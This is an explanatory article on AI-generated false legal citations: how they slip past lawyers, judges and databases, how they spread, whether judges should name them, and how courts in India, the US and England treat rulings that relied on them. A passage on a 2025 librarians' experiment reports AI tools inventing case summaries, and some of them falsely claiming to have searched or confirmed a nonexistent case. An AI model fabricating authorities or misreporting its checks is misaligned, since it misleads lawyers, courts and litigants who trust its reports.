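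The reviewing lawyer at the CPS could have caught the error in June, and the CPS regarded the failure to do so as the critical one. The barrister could also have caught it when repeating the citations, and the appellants' lawyers had eight months to find it. The judge at the permission stage only had to decide whether the appeals deserved a hearing, which may not require reading every supporting case. The false cases may also have attracted little attention because they supported a correct statement of law. Sweeting held that *Pilecki* is still binding, so two more decisions following it would not have looked odd to anyone who knew the subject.

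The barrister eventually searched for the two cases, failed to find them and told the CPS. The outline argument of February 2, 2026, omitted them without explanation. The appellants' lawyers had independently discovered the same problem and wrote to the CPS the next day, a week before the hearing. The false cases therefore had no effect on the argument or the judgment. They are very unlikely to have decided the permission stage either, because the court gave permission to the side they were cited against.

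In a letter on March 3, the CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI. Senior managers had reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. The CPS also said that counsel had not noticed the error until the appellants raised it. That was wrong, and Sweeting repeated it in his draft judgment. The CPS corrected it on June 9, after the parties had received the draft in the ordinary way. Like the citations, the statement about counsel had gone unchecked, but this time the parties saw the draft judgment containing it before the judgment became final.

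Matthew Lee, whose British tracker includes many such cases, makes a similar point to Mixon. In Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, he warns that later readers may assume someone has checked material because it appears more than once. The barrister's submissions partly support this, but nobody has explained why the barrister repeated the cases in June and did not look for them until the following winter.

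When lawyers pass work to one another, they can also leave out the information that would have prompted someone to check it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, two firms represented the plaintiff. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief about which of the insurer's documents were confidential. ABA Journal quotes his admission that he used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, two of them products sold to lawyers. He didn't mention AI when he sent the outline to K&L Gates, and the lawyers there put the material into the brief without asking how he had prepared it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

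According to the sanctions order on file at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Michael Wilner received the ten-page brief on April 14, 2025. Wilner was a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle this part of the case. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The two sides had filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers could not object before Wilner read the plaintiff's brief.

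Wilner found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to Westlaw to read them. A long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real 1985 California decision, seemed to support the plaintiff strongly, but the decision did not contain those words. He emailed the lawyers about two authorities he could not confirm. K&L Gates sent a revised brief without those two the same day, and an associate thanked him for catching them, but about half a dozen other errors remained. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

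Wilner wrote that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order. This is his own account of what he might have done, but it is believable because the false authorities had impressed him and he looked them up to learn more. A judge who was equally impressed but had less time might have relied on the brief without checking it. The plaintiff's lawyers pointed out that the invented material wasn't far off on the law, which Wilner dismissed as "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". He threw out their briefs, refused the documents they had asked for and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. About $26,100 of this covered his own work on the problem, and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal fees.

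### Drafting by the judge's own staff

Opponents can challenge false material in a brief before the judge rules, but when it comes from chambers, the parties first see it in the order. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that an appeals court later found in the order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been parties. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) identifies one of them as the Mississippi Library Association. The order also named as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it listed. It relied on statements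 from four people who do not appear in the record, and it attributed to the statute four phrases that are not in the text, including "institutional bias".

Only the invented phrases are strictly false authorities. The rest is invented evidence and parties, but it all reached the public record in the same way. In October Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate about the errors. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches for information and writes up an answer, to compile public material from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. The order was an early draft that had skipped this review, and he called its release "a lapse in human oversight".

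Lawyers for the state knew who was suing them and what the statute said, and they pointed out the errors on July 22. The next day the court removed the order from public view and replaced it with a corrected version, also dated July 20. Wingate explained that he had not wanted anyone, including self-represented litigants, to think they should cite a flawed draft. The state asked the court to restore the original to the record, but the court refused and called the errors "clerical".

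The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had questioned this citation in July 2025, but Wingate's letter, dated three months later, does not mention it. His explanation that a draft went out before anyone had reviewed it accounts for the first order but not the second, which somebody had presumably read in order to correct it. Similarly, the lawyers in *Lacey* removed the two citations Wilner questioned and left the others. In both cases, the known errors were good reason to distrust the entire document, but the people correcting it did not check the rest carefully enough.

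Wingate told Grassley that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printouts should keep out nonexistent cases, because Westlaw has no copy to print, but they would do less to catch a real case that a clerk has misread. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, whose *CorMedix* opinion had similar problems, instead barred his clerks and interns from drafting with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

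On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated a longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had later granted against the same law and reassigned the case to another judge. The majority cited the fabrications in the first order, the nonexistent case in the corrected one, and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* quotes the majority's phrase "sloppy edicts". The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it penalized nobody. Indian courts have also had to deal with false authorities in judicial rulings.

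### When one check weakens the next

Several checks in a row ought to stop most errors, but how many they stop depends on whether the checkers work independently. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Its percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose lawyers cite 100 false cases in their briefs. Opponents catch 60, and those go no further. The court checks the remaining 40 and misses 30 percent of them, so 12 reach an order. Now suppose the opponents' silence reassures the judge, who assumes the other side would have complained about an invented case. The judge looks less carefully and misses 80 percent of the 40, so 32 reach an order. That is more than two and a half times as many, even though opponents caught the same number as before.

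If *m* is the share of false cases that opponents miss, and *c* is the share of those that the court also misses, the share that reaches an order is *m* × *c*. If the court checks less carefully when nobody has objected, *c* is higher than the court's ordinary miss rate, and using the ordinary rate would understate the result. Suppose opponents miss 40 of 100 false cases and the court then misses 80 percent of those, so that 32 reach an order. With no opponent, a court that missed 30 percent would let through 30, slightly fewer. On these figures, the opponent's check reduces the number that get through only if *c* is below 75 percent, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

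The false authorities that opponents miss are probably harder to catch than average, so a court may catch a smaller share of them than usual, even if it ignores the opponent's silence. Invented holdings, for instance, are likely to get past both the opponent and the judge.

The rate at which opponents miss false citations varies too. It was in effect 100 percent in *Lacey*, where the briefs arrived together, so catching the false citations depended entirely on Wilner. The rate may also rise when both sides rely on AI. In June, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reported that a judge had removed the lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

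Real cases offer some support for the pessimistic version of the example. In *Payne* and the California dog case, the opponent did not object and the court adopted the false authorities. A judge can catch a false case that the opponent missed, as happened in *Lacey*, but we can't tell how often from *Payne* and the dog case, because they came to light only after the checks had failed.

The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) is a counterexample to Mixon's claim that citation laundering fails as soon as anyone in the chain stops and checks. A mother asked a court in Fresno for an order protecting her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788. A real case has that name, but it dates from 2004, has a different citation and concerns a change to a custody order.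 The brief also misstated the statute, treating fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement when it is one of four alternative kinds of abuse.

The mother's lawyer pointed out the invented case and the misreading of the statute before the final ruling. The judge ruled for the father anyway, in a passage that matched the father's brief word for word except that "Mother" replaced her first name. The passage also reproduced a missing space after a section symbol, and the Court of Appeal inferred that the judge may have copied and pasted the text. The court reversed the decision in May 2026. The misreading of the statute was probably more harmful than the invented case, because it gave the mother something narrower and harder to prove, while the invented case supported only one part of the ruling.

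The worked example leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that a false case goes no further once an opponent has caught it. If courts instead adopt 5 percent of the 60 false cases that opponents expose, three more reach an order. The total rises from 12 to 15 if the court checks independently, and from 32 to 35 if it takes the opponent's silence as reassurance.

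## How a false authority is repeated after it appears in a judgment

A false authority in a judgment can spread in three ways. A later litigant may cite the judgment without noticing that it misstates the law. A legal database may store an invented case as if it were real. An AI tool may pick up an invented case from a judgment that mentions it only to condemn it, and present it to someone else as law. At least one litigant has cited a faulty judgment, and the two main American publishers have made and corrected mistakes in their databases. There is much less evidence about AI tools, although Australian judges give this danger as their reason for removing the names of false cases.

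### A litigant cites a judgment that misstates the law

The clearest example is *In re CorMedix*, a shareholder lawsuit in the federal court in New Jersey. CorMedix developed DefenCath, a solution for preventing catheter infections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it in February 2021 and again in August 2022, both times partly because of problems at the Spanish factory that would make it. CorMedix's share price fell by more than half after each announcement. In *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, Judge Julien Neals (2025) summarizes the shareholders' claim that executives kept reassuring investors despite an internal audit finding that the factory would never pass an FDA inspection. On June 30, 2025, Neals denied CorMedix's request to dismiss the claim.

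Shareholders in this kind of suit have to show scienter, which means that the executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about it. Their complaint must include facts that strongly suggest this, usually before they have seen any of the company's internal documents. Both sides therefore argue from earlier decisions about which facts were enough. Neals's opinion described three of those decisions as helping shareholders when the shareholders had lost. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the July 22 letter in which Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, pointed this out.

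| Decision cited | Description in the June 30 opinion | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (New Jersey, 2024) | Applied the "core operations doctrine", under which a court assumes that executives know about problems with the company's main products | Dismissed the claim and rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine |
| *In re Intelligroup* (New Jersey, 2007) | Held that executives made actionable misstatements by signing certifications while knowing of serious failures in internal controls | Dismissed the claim and did not infer knowledge from the certifications |
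| *Stichting Pensioenfonds Metaal en Techniek v. Verizon* (given as New York, 2021; probably New Jersey, 2025) | Found that access to internal emails and memos supported scienter | Dismissed the claim, rejected the arguments for scienter and did not discuss emails or memos |

The opinion also contained at least five quotations that were not in the decisions it cited for them, such as "classic evidence of scienter". It attributed two more to CorMedix and its chief executive, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Those two were invented evidence, not false authorities, but they were serious in a case about whether the company had lied.

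All three cases exist, so a lawyer who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong except the court and year given for *Stichting*. The errors also made the opinion more attractive to other shareholders. Shareholders of another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, were opposing a motion to dismiss in the same federal district. Their lawyers filed the *CorMedix* opinion as supplemental authority, which is how parties tell a judge about a relevant decision issued after they filed their briefs. The opinion did not bind the judge, but a new decision from the same district in a similar case can be persuasive.

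Outlook's lawyers at Cooley checked the opinion and told the court in July that it contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies". The shareholders' lawyers then said they would withdraw the filing, and *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reported in August that they had stopped relying on the opinion. *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (Above the Law, 2025) warned that the hallucinations were "burrowing their way into the record". The warning was reasonable, but the opinion is known to have spread to only one filing, which stood for a few weeks at most, and no report identifies a judge who relied on it.

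An extract from Lichtman's letter in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) shows that he told Neals about the dispute in *Outlook* and left him to decide what to do, without asking him to reconsider the ruling. The next day Neals announced that he had issued the opinion in error and had the clerk remove it from the docket, the court's public list of documents in the case. On August 19 he issued a corrected 60-page opinion, again refusing to dismiss the shareholders' claim in *CorMedix*. Shareholders in other cases could therefore cite a corrected decision with the same outcome.

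Senator Grassley, who also wrote to Judge Wingate in Mississippi, wrongly complained to Neals in October that the corrected opinion did not mention the withdrawn one (Grassley, 2025). It has a footnote stating that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the footnote does not list the errors, so a lawyer who had taken notes from the June version would not learn from it that *Dang* was decided the other way.

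Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned this, but only by word of mouth, and he has since put the ban in writing. The intern's work went into an early draft, which the court released before the usual reviews. Neals said he removed the opinion so that no one, including self-represented litigants, would rely on it in future cases. He wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That may be true, but his letter does not mention *Outlook*, where a litigant had already relied on the opinion and the opposing lawyers had done the work of exposing it.

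Copies of the opinion remained after it was removed. Lichtman had attached one to his letter as an exhibit, and Grassley still cited that exhibit in his October letter. Anyone who had downloaded the opinion in the first three weeks would also have a copy, with nothing on it to show that Neals had withdrawn it.

A citator might not have helped during those three weeks. LexisNexis (2025) describes an "At Risk" signal that marks a decision if it relies on another decision for a point of law that a later court has rejected. The *CorMedix* opinion was wrong whether or not a later court overruled *Dang*, because *Dang* had never supported it, so finding the error required reading *Dang*.

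### A database stores the false case

A false case in a legal database could mislead many more people than one in a single filing, because lawyers use these databases to check whether a case is real. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both reproduced the full text of the fake case *Varghese* from Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* and added links to its citations, including those to other fake cases.

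A UNC librarian who had been watching for the ruling that night emailed contacts at the databases the next morning. Within a few days, both databases had replaced the text of the fake opinion with an image of it and added disclaimers. Readers can still see what ChatGPT wrote, but an ordinary word search will not find it, and the linking software has no text to process.

This was a smaller mistake than listing *Varghese* as a separate case, because the text was part of the *Mata* ruling, where Castel explains at length that *Varghese* is fake. UNC Law Library does not describe a separate entry for it, and there seems to be no known example of a major publisher creating one for any hallucinated case. Such an entry is unlikely because publishers get their decisions from courts, which don't issue invented ones. The greater risk is that a genuine decision brings a false authority into the database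 by citing it.

Links are harder to control because software can recognize a citation by its volume, reporter and page, and link it to whatever case appears there. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. A link on *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, one of the false citations inside *Varghese*, would take the reader to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. A reader who clicked it would see that something was wrong, but one who didn't might take the link as evidence that *Holliday* exists.

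By June 2026 Westlaw and Lexis were putting a notice at the top of decisions that discuss suspected false authorities. Westlaw usually adds its notice within a day or two of the decision. The notice describes the citations as "unverified" and probably generated by AI tools that a party or lawyer used. It adds that they remain in the text as part of the official record but have no links. Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a red exclamation mark in a pink triangle. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the problem was the case, the name, the quotation or the holding. UNC Law Library described the new Lexis system as a kind of quarantine, intended to stop links from a fake case to a real one, and expected Westlaw to do something similar.

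The publishers' wording has become more cautious. A notice that Charlotin quotes from a Tennessee decision of November 2025 refers to citations that are "incorrect or do not actually exist". Perhaps the publishers have found that they cannot always be sure, but "may be invalid" is a weak description of a case that a judge has found to be fictitious.

Westlaw's notice also states that the false citations are "not attributable to the Court". This is correct for *Mata*, but it would be wrong for the trial court orders in *Shahid* and *Payne*, where the judges had adopted the false cases as reasons for their rulings. Those orders are also more dangerous. The judge in *Mata* tells readers that *Varghese* is fake, but a reader of the original order in *Shahid* would have had no warning. The publishers mostly add notices to decisions in which a court has already discussed the problem, so they have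 nothing to act on when a judge unknowingly relies on a false authority. The lack of a working link might still make a careful reader suspicious.

### An AI tool repeats a case that a judge condemned

An AI tool could pick up a false case from a judgment through search or training. A web search tool may find the judgment and pass part of it to the model. Search systems often divide long documents into short passages, and a passage from the middle of *Varghese* looks much like any other appeals court opinion. If the passage leaves out Castel's warning and explanation, the model has no obvious sign that the case is fake. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake in 2024 when it relied on a later decision's description of the overruled *Casey* test.

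Training is probably a weaker route for obscure cases. If Kalai and colleagues are right about one-off facts, a model may retain little of an invented name that appears in a single tribunal decision. Hundreds of decisions and articles discuss *Mata*, which gives a model many more chances to learn the name *Varghese*. But nearly all of them describe *Varghese* as fake, so a model that learned the name would probably learn that too.

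No published case or test appears to show an AI tool confirming a false case because a judgment had named it. The nearest evidence is an experiment from early 2025. Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations* explains that law librarians received a research inquiry containing a citation they could not trace and concluded that AI had probably invented it. They then asked several AI tools to summarize a nonexistent case, *Johnson v Smith & Co* [2015] EWCA Civ 1230, whose citation has the correct form for a decision of the English Court of Appeal. McLaren and Rowe (2025) describe the study in *You're right to be skeptical!*, and Inner Temple Library's *Question-and-response experiment* (2025) reproduces the answers.

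Six of the eight tools and versions made up a summary, all except Claude and the paid version of ChatGPT. The free version of ChatGPT described a dispute over a property sale, and Meta AI described a dishonest employee at a law firm. In Meta AI's summary, the court applied a Supreme Court decision from 2016, a year after the supposed judgment. Copilot, Perplexity and both versions of Gemini wrote about undisclosed commissions on loans. Copilot and Perplexity later mentioned a real 2024 case on that subject, *Johnson v FirstRand Bank*, whose name and topic had probably influenced their answers.

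When the librarians asked whether the case was made up, five of the six tools that had invented a summary answered that it was. Perplexity answered that it was not, even though the same answer said its search results contained nothing about the case. The five admissions may not reflect any real check, because the question hinted at the answer. The free version of Gemini, for instance, claimed to have searched legal databases just after stating that it could not access legal documents. The Federal Court of Australia's April 2026 practice note, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GPN-AI)*, warns that these tools may confirm that information is accurate when it is not.

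The experiment shows that some tools would elaborate on a false case when given its name. It does not show that a judgment can cause this, because the librarians did not take the citation from one. The models are also nearly two years old. A direct test would ask current tools about invented cases that judges have named and others that judges have redacted, then compare the answers. The tools might even handle the named cases better, because a search for *Varghese* should lead to *Mata* and to Castel's explanation that the case is fake. A search for a case that no judgment has named finds nothing, and in 2025 most of the tools made something up when that happened.

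### When copying dies out and when it grows

Whether a false authority spreads depends on how many people use the document that contains it and how many of them check. A simple model, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, shows how these combine. Let *n* be the number of later documents that draw on a false source, and let *u* be the share of them that copy the false authority unchecked. The average number of new copies from each source is then

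*R* = *n* × *u*.

Each copy can itself be copied, so the expected number of documents in the chain, counting the original, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ and so on, where *R* is the average number of later documents that copy the false authority from each source. If *R* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *R*). Suppose five later documents draw on each source and one in ten of them repeats the false authority without checking it. Then *R* = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the chain averages two documents. Most chains are shorter than the average because, if the five authors act independently, 59 percent of chains (0.9⁵) stop at the original, while a few longer chains raise the average.

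With 20 later documents and the same rate of copying, *R* is 2. On average the original leads to two copies, then four, then eight, which makes 15 documents after three rounds, counting the original. There is about an 18 percent chance that the chain dies out by luck. *R* would fall below 1 only if fewer than 5 percent of people copied without checking.

These numbers are invented, and the model probably exaggerates how long real chains last because it assumes that every copy attracts as many users as the original. A copy in a lawyer's brief will usually attract few users outside that case, while a judgment may attract many. The model also leaves out corrections. The *CorMedix* opinion led to one known copy before Outlook's lawyers objected, and both the copy and the original were withdrawn within weeks. An appeals court decision with the same errors would be more worrying, because lower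 courts would have to follow it and lawyers would cite it far more often.

The two variables help distinguish the remedies. Withdrawing a faulty judgment reduces *n*, because fewer people will use it. Warnings and blocked links reduce *u* by prompting readers to check. A judge's decision whether to print the name of a false case may affect both, possibly in opposite directions.

### Whether judges should name false cases

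The Federal Court of Australia has gone furthest toward keeping false citations out of its judgments. In March 2025 it dismissed an appeal by Gaye Luck, who represented herself in a dispute with the government over her pension and mobility allowance. She had asked Justice Rofe to step aside, citing an earlier case in which the judge had supposedly refused to do so. That case did not exist, and the citation belonged to an unrelated judgment. In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia*, Rofe, Hespe and Kennett (2025) suspected that a language model had produced the reference. They replaced the case name and citation with "[citation redacted]" so that AI systems with access to the judgment would not spread the false information.

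Five months later, in *JML Rose v Jorgensen (No 3)*, Justice Wheatley did the same for the same reason, but the approach has not become a general rule. The court's 2026 practice note on AI warns about fictitious cases but does not address whether judges should redact them.

English judges usually print the names of false authorities in their judgments. The 2026 extradition judgment about the Crown Prosecution Service's false citations, for example, names *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. Matthew Lee, who keeps the British tracker, argues in Counsel magazine that litigants, lawyers and AI systems may pick up the invented cases from official judgments and use them again. Jim Sturman, a senior barrister, has called on English judges to stop naming the cases. In a LinkedIn post that the Law Gazette reported in 2026, he suggested that judges could write "fake case 1" instead.

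Sturman is concerned that naming false cases will embed them in the law reports. They cannot formally become precedents this way, because the judge who names them also declares that they do not exist. In practice, someone could still see the name without the explanation, perhaps in a search result or an AI tool's answer, but there is no known example of this.

The best available evidence on the effect of naming a false case in a judgment comes from *Varghese*, the most prominent example. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* hundreds of times, but UNC Law Library found only one that had cited *Varghese*. This was the Fifth Circuit, which mentioned the fake case as a warning when it disciplined a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026). As far as anyone knows, no court had mistaken *Varghese* for a real case in the almost three years since it was named in *Mata*.

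*Varghese*, however, is an unusually favorable example for supporters of naming, because it is probably the best-known fake case in the world and most people who open *Mata* do so to read about hallucination. In the model's terms, *n* is large but *u* is close to zero. A fake case mentioned in one sentence of a long tribunal decision would have fewer readers, but they would be less likely to recognize it as fake. The count also covers only court decisions, so it would not include a litigant's brief that cited *Varghese* if the judge ignored the citation.

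Naming false cases also has benefits. Lee acknowledges that full citations have greatly helped people who study why hallucinations happen. Castel's ruling, for instance, lets anyone work out which parts of the *Varghese* citation ChatGPT got wrong. Publishing the citation also lets readers check a judge's finding that a case does not exist. In *Luck*, they have to take the judges' word for it unless they can get the court file.

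Naming a false case in a judgment also helps lawyers who come across it later, because they can search for the name and find the judgment that exposes it. If the judge wrote "fake case 1" instead, the search finds nothing, and they may spend hours trying to establish whether the case is fake or merely missing from their database. Redacting the name does not remove the false case from the original brief or prevent an AI tool from producing it again.

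Suppose that 20 documents draw on each source of a false case (*n* = 20) and 10 percent of them copy it without checking, so *R* is 2. If a judge then names the case, and enough people find the judgment to reduce unchecked copying to 4 percent, *R* falls to 0.8 and the average chain is five documents long instead of growing without limit. But if naming the case also helped AI tools to spread it, so that *n* rose above 50, *R* would be higher than before. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often AI tools pick up false cases from judgments, which nobody has measured.

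Redaction works best for cases that are entirely invented and makes much less sense for invented quotations and holdings attributed to real cases. If Neals had published a list of corrections to the June opinion with the name *Dang v. Amarin* removed, lawyers who had relied on his description of the case would not have known which case to reread. For an invented holding, it is safer to name the case and state what the court actually decided.

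As a compromise, the American publishers keep the name of an invented case but remove the link. The reader can still search for the case and find out that it is false, and the notice at the top makes misunderstanding less likely. But these protections exist only on Westlaw and Lexis. The same judgment may also appear without the notice on a court's own website or in a free collection, where AI tools that search the open web are more likely to find it.

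## Whether a decision that relied on a false authority can stand

A publisher can put a warning on a judgment that relied on a false authority, but only a court can cancel it, and courts disagree about when to do so. An Indian high court upheld one such ruling because the law in it was correct, but a few months later the Supreme Court of India decided to cancel every such ruling. Courts in Georgia, California and England have taken positions in between.

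### The Indian Supreme Court's zero-tolerance rule

The strictest rule comes from an insolvency dispute. Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent money to a utilities company, and Essel Infraprojects guaranteed the debt. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal did so on August 28, 2024, appointing an insolvency professional and imposing a moratorium, which stops creditors from pursuing the company separately. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a demerger and a later merger had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that the bank had given up the guarantee by not mentioning it in a renewed loan letter in 2017.

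The appellate tribunal dismissed Singh's appeal in September 2025. It relied on a clause in the guarantee and listed six Supreme Court of India decisions that the first tribunal had cited. Singh's lawyer then told the Supreme Court that these authorities were fake or misquoted. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe looked up all six, and the Court's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) records what they found.

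| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The citation belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | The citation is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | The citation does not exist |
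| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | The citation is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | The citation does not exist |

The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, neither side had a chance to object to them before the ruling. The appellate tribunal could have checked the authorities, but it repeated the list.

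On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court canceled both rulings. It held that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the outcome. Courts must cancel a decision if even "an iota" of such material enters the decision-making process. The judges reasoned that false precedents damage the integrity of the process, and that a correct result does not repair this damage. They compared false precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the harm until it is catastrophic.

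The Court expressed no opinion on whether Essel was liable, which was open to dispute. The clause the appellate tribunal relied on protects the guarantee if Essel merges with another company, but the quoted text does not mention a demerger, which was part of Singh's argument. The bank's application went back to the first tribunal, 22 months after that tribunal had granted it.

The rule is broader than this case required. The tribunal had given the six authorities as reasons, so a rule cancelling decisions in which a judge relies on a false authority would have been enough. Read literally, the word "iota" would also cover the English extradition appeals, where a judge gave permission to appeal while the prosecution's papers contained two invented cases. That would be an odd result, because the permission went to the side that the cases were cited against. In the rulings known so far, Indian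 courts have used the rule only against orders that cited false authorities.

Two months later, a different pair of Supreme Court judges applied the rule to a customs official. The official had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya 4.25 billion rupees, about $45 million according to *India's top court scraps $45m customs penalty over AI-hallucinated cases* (Patel, 2026), for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones to pay a lower tariff. *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) found that the official had cited nonexistent cases and fake citations, as well as real cases that do not contain the rules the official drew from them. The judges canceled the penalty, and the high court ruling that had upheld it, without considering whether Gadiya had misdescribed the diamonds. They ordered another officer of the same rank to decide the case again. The government's lawyer did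 not contest this.

*Gadiya* makes the rule harder to apply by including invented holdings. Judges and officials also misread real cases without using AI, and on an ordinary appeal a misreading usually matters only if it led to the wrong result. The Indian rule makes the decision void, even if the result was right, when a court concludes that AI caused the misreading. A party's right to a new hearing could then depend on a guess about how an official did the research. Datta did not have to decide whether misreadings alone would be enough, because the official had also cited cases that do not exist.

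### Upholding the order if the law was right

The most lenient approach comes from *Gummadi Usha Rani*, a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports on its physical features. The defendants asked the court to reject the report, alleging that the commissioner had not used a surveyor and had colluded with the plaintiffs. The trial judge refused on August 19, 2025, in an order that cited four nonexistent Supreme Court decisions. According to TaxGuru's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Alone Do Not Vitiate Judicial Orders* (2026), the judge told the high court that she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the cases were genuine. She could not find them afterward in the official databases or law reports.

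Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari upheld her order on January 21, 2026. Under his test, quoted in LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* (2026), an order can stand if its legal principles are correct and the judge has applied them correctly to the facts. A higher court should step in if the principle "is not the law of the land" or if reliance on the false cases led to a mistake in applying it. Tilhari found no such mistake. A commissioner's report is only a piece of evidence, and the defendants could still challenge it at trial and cross-examine the commissioner.

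Tilhari took the false citations seriously. His judgment lists the harms of fictitious opinions in nearly the same words as Judge Castel used in *Mata*. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents* reports that he also advised judges to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence". He treated the citations as a reason for warnings and better practice, but judged the order itself by its effect on the parties.

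The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India, where Narasimha and Aradhe, the judges who later decided Singh's appeal, heard the case. In their order of February 27, *Gummadi Usha Rani versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report in the meantime. They also appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist them and asked the government's law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond.

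The Court listed the case for March 10, but no later order seems to be publicly available. The July ruling in Singh's case does not mention Tilhari's decision, but it leaves little room for his test because it binds every high court and makes the effect of the false authority irrelevant. His reasoning still matters outside India because it resembles how appeals courts treat most other mistakes.

### Harmless error

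Most appeals courts leave a decision alone if the mistake was harmless. Trials are full of small mistakes, and few cases would end if each one led to a new hearing. In a dispute over legal fees, the California Court of Appeal (2014) explained that the person appealing must show both that the decision was wrong and that the error was prejudicial. An error is usually prejudicial in California if there is a reasonable chance that the person would have done better without it. Under a related principle, known in some states as the tipsy coachman rule, American courts uphold a decision that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

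Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, argues that California should make an exception for invented authorities and reverse automatically, with no inquiry into prejudice. "You cannot judge the route when you cannot trust the map," he writes. This is convincing when the judge had a choice among lawful outcomes, but not on a pure question of law, which an appeals court decides afresh without needing the trial judge's reasoning. If a judge cites an invented case for the correct length of a filing deadline, the appeals court can look up the deadline. But many rulings, such as how to divide the care of a child, leave the judge a choice. An appeals court normally defers to that choice because it assumes that the judge understood the governing principles. If some of those principles came from an invented case, that assumption fails, and the appeals court cannot know what the judge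 would otherwise have done.

The Georgia Court of Appeals faced this difficulty in the *Shahid* divorce case. Watkins pointed out that the two nonexistent decisions were the only cases the trial court's order cited, so the order contained no genuine case law to review. The appeals court had no transcript, so it could not decide for itself whether the husband had looked hard enough for his wife. It also could no longer presume that the trial court had followed the law. Watkins concluded that meaningful review was impossible, without requiring proof that genuine cases would have changed the result.

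The wife had argued that the order was "void on its face". Under a Georgia statute, any court can treat a void judgment as having no legal effect whenever it becomes relevant, but a merely faulty order stands until a court vacates it. Watkins cited the statute in a footnote about the wife's claim that the court had no jurisdiction over her. The court vacated the order but did not hold that the false cases made it void.

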